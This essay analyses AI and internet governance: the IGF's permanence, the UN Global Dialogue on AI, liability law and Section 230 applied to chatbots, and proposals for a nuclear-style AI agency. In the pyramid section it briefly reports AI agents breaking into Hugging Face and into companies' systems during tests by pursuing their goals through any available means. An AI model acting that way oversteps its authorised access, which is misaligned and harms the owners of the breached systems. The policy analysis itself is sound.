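The UN created the IGF with a temporary mandate, which it renewed in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an outcome document that made the IGF permanent. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* reports that governments will review WSIS again in 2035. In the draft, governments only "take note" of the São Paulo guidelines, which does not commit anyone to following them.

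Nobody challenged the IGF's permanence, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*. The disputes were about money and the role of governments. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that developing countries in particular worried that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shaped decisions that affected them. Late in the talks, negotiators discussed a governmental segment within the IGF, but settled on a dialogue among governments that everyone else may join.

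This compromise still worries supporters of the forum. Kleinwächter writes in the DENIC review that an expert group that met in New York in April 2026 recommended adapting existing ministerial meetings, because a separate track might eventually turn the IGF into a negotiation between governments. Gahnberg (2026), in *From Commitments to Practice*, gives the Internet Society's view that the forum still needs secure funding and that the new dialogue must not create a two-tier system. The Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025) responds "Yawn" to another ten years of WSIS and, as its title suggests, sees the UN as absorbing the forum.

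Kurbalija had argued for years that the UN should improve the IGF rather than start again, so this was largely the result he wanted. But in the webinar a few weeks later, he said that although he could spend hours on the IGF and the conclusion of WSIS, what mattered was whether parliaments and diplomats could protect people's digital interests. He thought they were getting worse at it. He said inclusive governance had survived "at least notionally", and he expected 2026 to bring many events and discussions but no real advance.

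### What AI governance can borrow

The UN set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance instead of giving the IGF responsibility for AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the yearly WSIS Forum. Although Kurbalija has warned about duplication, he had called the proposed panel a good way to discuss AI's long-term risks reasonably. The new bodies have few ties to the old ones. Kleinwächter notes that co-chair Maria Ressa, who also helped lead an IGF panel, is the only internet governance expert among the scientific panel's 40 members.

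In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier and Hickok of the Global Network Initiative and their co-author Kakkar (2026) discuss what the Dialogue could learn from WSIS. They credit WSIS with bringing in people from outside government and linking digital policy to development, and they think it was wise to avoid a global treaty and leave technical standards to other bodies. Their main criticism is that WSIS produced too few tangible results and no effective way to hold anyone to account.

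The Dialogue may not be able to keep those strengths and lose that weakness. A forum that cannot make decisions is easier to keep open, because governments risk little by letting others in. Pielemeier and colleagues want participants to make ambitious commitments and the UN to track them publicly. Tracking would embarrass companies that break their commitments, but it would have little effect on companies that don't make any.

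Mok is more sceptical about borrowing from the internet. In his CircleID essay he argues that ICANN grew out of unusual conditions. The American government wanted to hand over the job of coordinating domain names, and a community of engineers was ready to help design the new arrangements. Somebody has to do this job because each domain name must be unique, and domain fees pay for the organisation that does it. AI has no equivalent need for a central coordinator, since countries can each train their own models, and many would like to. Mok would still carry over the principle that people outside big companies and governments should share in decisions.

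Sophia Bekele, an entrepreneur who fought ICANN over the .africa domain, replied in the CircleID article *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that ICANN often fails to follow that principle. She cites more than a dozen cases in which applicants and others sought an independent review of its decisions. In one, the winner received $235,000 in fees but still did not get the domains it wanted. Another lasted eleven years and ended in January 2026, when it emerged that the company bringing it had not legally existed since 2018.

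Bekele has a stake here, since she won her own review but did not get .africa. A list of disputes will also always show an institution at its worst. She thought Mok was recommending ICANN as a model for AI. He denied it, although she found a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model". Her cases are still a useful warning that a formal right to challenge a decision can be worth little without a remedy.

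Kleinwächter would carry over more than either of them, including broad participation and openness, but he sees two important differences. AI poses greater risks than the early internet, which technical experts could safely run from day to day, so AI needs more rules. AI systems also act with much more autonomy. His example is a weapon that identifies a person and decides to kill without human approval. An annual discussion forum is much less suited to a technology that could do irreversible harm between meetings than to a network whose engineers can usually repair their mistakes.

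Konstantinos Komaitis, who wrote about the Geneva Dialogue for Tech Policy Press, thinks AI lacks even the basic agreement behind the internet. The internet's builders agreed that networks should be able to connect regardless of who owned them, even while governments fought over censorship and privacy. Governments do not agree on whether to speed AI up, restrain it or share it more widely. American and Chinese representatives came to Geneva, he writes, but were reluctant to make collective commitments. Monopolies, surveillance and military uses received much less attention than safety and inclusion. The United States had already voted against the appointment of the scientific panel, and a White House official had said in February that the country would "totally reject global governance of AI".

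Komaitis is right about the contrast, but the internet's shared goal was unusually easy to keep. A network that refused to connect mostly cut off its own users, and governments that wanted censorship could connect first and censor afterwards. The telegraph union had the same advantage, but limits on dangerous models do not, and including more people in the discussion does not change that. Kurbalija wrote in 2024 that new bodies cannot make up for a lack of political will. He was arguing against founding more of them, but his point applies equally to making an old one permanent.

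## Liability law, platform immunity and the proposal for a nuclear-style AI agency

Kurbalija wants courts to do most of the work that others would give to new AI institutions. He makes the case in Modern Diplomacy's *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (2025), an article he wrote for the week of the Paris AI summit. It has four steps:

1. Law regulates relations among people, whatever tools they use.
2. AI is a tool, so existing law on defamation, defective products, discrimination and fraud already covers the people who build it, deploy it and profit from it.
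3. The main obstacle is immunity, above all the American platform law of 1996, known as Section 230, which stops courts from treating platforms as the publisher of users' posts.
4. Without that immunity, courts could deal with most harms, and governments would need new rules only exceptionally.

### Builders, oxen and horses

The oldest law Kurbalija cites on liability is the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, nearly 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if a badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. At the 2025 IGF panel transcribed by Digital Watch, Kurbalija applied the principle of responsibility to himself. His organisation uses AI to report on conferences, and he said that if the system attributed to a panellist something they had not said, he would be responsible, because nobody had forced him to set it up.

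The code supports Kurbalija on responsibility, but it has separate rules for builders, boatmen and the owners of oxen. If an ox gored a passer-by to death, its owner owed nothing unless the authorities had warned him that the animal gored and he had neither padded its horns nor tied it up. An AI agent acts without its owner choosing each step, so it resembles the ox more than the house.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Mike Masnick observes on Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person. It could be the company that trained the model, the business that built a product on it or the customer who gave the instruction. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta raised this problem at the IGF panel, saying that Meta tests its open models before releasing them but cannot see how others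 use them. Delaware officials proposed in July 2026 to grant corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). That could make it even harder to identify a responsible person, because someone harmed by such a firm might have nobody to sue except the firm itself.

Kurbalija's second authority is Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge who told a conference in 1996 that "the law of cyberspace" made no more sense as a subject than "the law of the horse". A course on horse law would collect cases about sales, kicks and veterinary care and miss the general principles behind them. Kurbalija infers that the internet needed no law of its own and that AI needs none either. But Easterbrook was mostly talking about how to study law, and he also advised lawmakers to clarify rules and create property rights where none existed. His warning against legislating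 for a technology that lawmakers barely understand better supports Kurbalija's argument.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied in a 1999 article, also called *The Law of the Horse*. He argued that law is one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, markets and architecture, which online means software. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in shops, because a shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. The same ban achieved little on the early web, where a customer's age was hidden, unless somebody changed the software.

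In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's account months earlier and staff had banned it, but the company did not tell the police because the activity did not meet its own threshold for reporting. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado points out that OpenAI could change its threshold again and that its pledge to do better gives no independent body the power to review its decisions. The company faces 38 lawsuits over the case. It may yet have to pay damages under existing law, but that law had not made clear beforehand when it had to call the police.

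### The "original sin" of 1996

Writing on CircleID, Kurbalija traces the problem of platform immunity to two events on 8 February 1996. In Davos, John Perry Barlow, a lyricist and internet activist, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told governments that they had no sovereignty online. In Washington, President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act, which contains Section 230. Kurbalija says the two reinforced each other, because the myth of a separate cyberspace helped justify special legal treatment. He is right that the separation was a myth, since every message passes through cables and servers in some country's territory.

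The origins of Section 230 don't fit this account well. Barlow wrote his declaration to protest the law Clinton signed that day, because it also banned "indecent" material online. The House of Representatives had approved an early version of Section 230 in August 1995, six months before Barlow published his declaration. Its sponsors, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, were reacting to a New York judgment against the online service Prodigy. The court had treated Prodigy as a publisher partly because it removed offensive posts, so a service that removed nothing was safer. Kurbalija also calls Section 230's immunity the first of its kind in history, but telegraph operators had limited their own liability by 1875.

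Kurbalija's account also assumes that Section 230's immunity caused much of the harm that followed. In 2000 the European Union gave hosts a weaker immunity, which they can lose if they learn of illegal material and leave it up, yet Europeans got the same platforms and many of the same problems. This suggests that liability for users' posts would have changed less than Kurbalija thinks, although it does not rule out Section 230 as a cause, because American companies grew under its stronger protection.

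### Who answers for a chatbot's words?

Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", in the wording quoted by the magazine Reason. When a chatbot writes a false accusation, it is hard to identify that other provider. Kurbalija blurs the distinction between hosting content and generating it. In the Modern Diplomacy article he complains about AI-made deepfakes and fraud that platforms host, which Section 230 may well cover. On CircleID he says that Section 230 protects companies when they release language models, which is much more doubtful.

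Even people with reason to defend Section 230 doubt that it covers generative AI. *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*, in Brown Political Review, reports that Cox and Wyden said in 2023 that they opposed extending the law to chatbots. At a Senate hearing that year, Senator Dick Durbin recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed on a podcast that it did not apply to generative AI. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, reproduces the exchange in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to settle the matter, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, Fortune reported in 2025.

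Courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects platforms that use AI. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts two rulings from the federal court in northern California. In 2024 a judge let X keep its protection although it used AI to moderate posts. In March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, a judge considered fraudulent advertisements that Meta's tools had allegedly helped to make. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue* (2026), Section 230 would not protect Meta if its AI had "literally" generated the text and images. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that such a tool works the same way whatever the advertiser intends, so the user should be responsible for the result. In a harder case, still pending, three teenagers allege that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, turned photos of them into sexual images. Miller (2026), in *US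 lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the suit to test the limits of the immunity.

AI companies have often relied on other defences:

- **Walters v. OpenAI.** ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law by arguing that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact. It chose not to invoke Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*
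- **The Florida State University shooting.** A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also relied on the constitutional protection of free speech.
- **Garcia v. Character Technologies.** A mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself argued that the chatbot was a defective product. The company and its partner Google settled in 2026, as Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports, so the case produced no final judgment on that theory.

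Companies could still use all of these defences if Section 230 were repealed. A claimant would still have to prove that the company owed a duty, breached it and caused the harm, which is difficult to do about a conversation with a chatbot.

Kurbalija's second step is stronger than his third. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over its chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal, the judge called the case a new frontier but said its opening stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

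German courts have gone further without any AI statute. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes a Munich ruling of 28 May 2026 on a Google "AI Overview" that wrongly accused a publisher of running subscription scams. A search engine that lists links is normally liable only after someone notifies it of a clear violation. But the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the pages it cited, so the court treated them as Google's own. It rejected Google's argument that readers could check for themselves, and held that the EU's AI Act did not apply. The order is only a temporary injunction, but courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm had reached similar positions through competition law and personality rights.

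Section 230 still strongly protects the platforms it was written for, but less than it used to. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company that loses an early argument for immunity cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will remove lawful posts because they cannot afford long lawsuits. She works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Barlow co-founded. Platforms do still win cases. In November, Goldman (2026) reported in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that they had defeated claims arising from the 2022 massacre.

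Kurbalija's warning may apply best to laws not yet passed. Marcus reports that OpenAI backed an Illinois measure to shield AI developers from liability for some of the worst harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Such a law would again grant immunity to a young industry.

### When lawmakers have to change the old rules

Kurbalija says product liability law will deal with a malfunctioning self-driving car. The EU's 1985 product liability directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The EU settled this without a special AI law, by replacing the directive in 2024. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software, including AI, and let a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They also cover medically recognised psychological harm, but not defamation or discrimination.

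On CircleID, Kurbalija contrasts AI companies with drug companies and with carmakers, which must recall faulty vehicles. American carmakers' duty to recall comes from a 1966 vehicle safety statute, and drug companies must get approval before they sell a medicine. Legislators added these duties because lawsuits were not preventing enough deaths and injuries.

Jhalak Kakkar, who used competition law to show how badly an old statute can fit internet platforms, also said on the IGF panel that people fifteen years ago did not foresee what social media would do to children's mental health. Unless somebody examines AI systems from the start, their harms may take five or ten years to surface. Courts can compensate the victims by then, but they rarely order a company to look for harms that nobody has noticed. Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating the university shooting, is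 now also asking for new legislation, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

In *How can legal wisdom from 19th-century Montenegro and Valtazar Bogišić help AI*, Kurbalija himself holds up a newly written law, Montenegro's civil code of 1888, as a model for AI governance. Montenegro's ruler evidently did not think existing rules were enough. He could have adopted the French Napoleonic Code, but instead he had Valtazar Bogišić write a code for the country. Bogišić spent years walking from village to village to learn its customs, then put the law into everyday language.

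The two positions are not quite contradictory, because Bogišić's code dealt with property and contracts in general, not with a particular technology. Kurbalija could say that countries should update their general law and avoid special statutes. That would be reasonable, and close to what the EU did with product liability, but very different from "We need no 'AI law'". He also wants local customs to shape AI because people will ask it about marriage and their children's education. The code is an awkward model for that, because Bogišić deliberately left family law out.

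### The pyramid

Kurbalija sorts the possible targets of regulation into a pyramid. Hardware and algorithms form the base. He considers them hard to regulate and too distant from AI's effects on society, and advises, "Leave them be". Data is in the middle, where he thinks governments should enforce privacy and copyright law. Uses, such as hiring or spreading defamation, are at the top, where he thinks regulation is most urgent. Slides from his organisation (Diplo (2024)) had presented hardware, data, algorithms and uses as possible targets of regulation, so his advice to leave hardware and algorithms alone seems to have come later.

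Kurbalija overstates how settled the middle layer is when he says that intellectual property law already forbids companies from training on copyrighted books without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled largely for AI companies on that question. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not. The other stressed that better evidence of market harm could change the outcome.

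A bigger problem is that Kurbalija's advice assumes harm begins when somebody uses a finished product. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its own models had breached three companies during security tests. Masnick doubts that the agents went "rogue", since they were pursuing the goals they had been given by whatever means worked. But that is still a fault in how developers train and test a model. Rules about hiring or advertising would not address that fault, and hacking law might do so only after a break-in.

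Kurbalija cites DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to the best American ones in January 2025, as evidence for leaving hardware alone. He says this "compact" model proved that limits on hardware are futile. R1 was cheap for its ability, but the full model has 671 billion weights, so it is hardly compact. DeepSeek also trained on large numbers of Nvidia chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money, which suggests that the embargo was having some effect.

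DeepSeek exposed a weakness in rules that apply above a fixed amount of computing power. If engineers learn to achieve the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, such a rule will not cover some models its drafters wanted to regulate. But the companies with the most chips can copy the efficient methods and still train stronger models.

### An atomic agency for AI

Kurbalija told the IGF panel that early calls for something like "the nuclear agency in Vienna" were knee-jerk reactions. He meant the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders had proposed a similar body for superintelligence in 2023. At his book launch, also transcribed by Digital Watch, he described that year's debate as irrational, and the AI safety summit at Bletchley as a stage for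 big companies that called their technology dangerous and asked governments to trust them. His suspicion is fair, since strict rules can protect the leading companies. But he misremembered the scientists' open letter of that year as a call to ban AI development, when it asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Researchers have taken the comparison more seriously, but many share Kurbalija's doubts about copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the research, AI changes faster than institutions do, and governments don't share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

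But Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for rivalry between powers, makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss and shows which mistakes to avoid. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and an AI treaty that froze the current ranking of countries would give China the same reason to object. Kurbalija himself uses July 1914 as a warning rather than a template, so he has little reason to object when others use the nuclear example the same way.

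The case for a treaty with inspections rests on advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and so are easier for inspectors to find than copied files. According to Hatz, Baker argued in 2023 that checking compliance could become no harder than it has been for nuclear weapons, provided that governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, concede that chips give off no radiation for detectors to find. They also concede that anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it, a problem with no close nuclear parallel.

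Whether this could work depends on whether AI has become a commodity, as Kurbalija says. A 2024 report by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The nuclear model suits AI best if it is very dangerous and needs scarce physical resources, and the internet model suits it if the risks are small. The hundreds of Chinese models and five-minute agents that Kurbalija cites show that ordinary AI is cheap and plentiful, but the most capable AI is not. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind.

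The lag between the leading models and open ones partly supports each side. A dangerous new ability will probably appear first at a few companies with enormous data centres that inspectors could find. But if open models match it within a year, inspection gives only a short time to prepare defences, unless the treaty also restricts the release of open models. Kurbalija would object strongly to such a restriction, because he wants small countries and communities to run their own AI.

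### Which risks come first?

At the book launch, Kurbalija sorted AI's risks by time. The immediate ones concerned education, jobs and academic publishing. In the medium term, he feared that a few companies would control human knowledge. He also accepted that in the long term "AI may destroy us". He wanted governments to assess this long-term risk with tools like those they use for climate change, without neglecting the other risks.

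This is more balanced than his Modern Diplomacy article, in which he dismisses long-term fears and recommends the precautionary principle, which he defines as "acting only when risks are very likely to occur". The usual meaning is nearly the opposite. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The UN climate convention, signed that year, contains the same principle, so his definition conflicts with the one used in the field he recommends as a model.

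The difference matters most for unlikely disasters. If there were a 5 per cent chance that an AI failure would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 50,000 deaths, but governments following Kurbalija's rule would wait. His ordering also assumes that the long-term risks are far away, which has been harder to believe since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

Liability alone is a poor answer to a disaster whose damage could exceed everything the company owns, because a company that cannot pay has less reason to prevent it. Nuclear power had this problem in the 1950s. Hatz notes that the special laws written for it often make the plant's operator liable, cap the amount, and require insurance or a government guarantee. A similar law for AI would keep Hammurabi's principle that builders are responsible for the houses they build, and would ensure that AI companies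 could pay.
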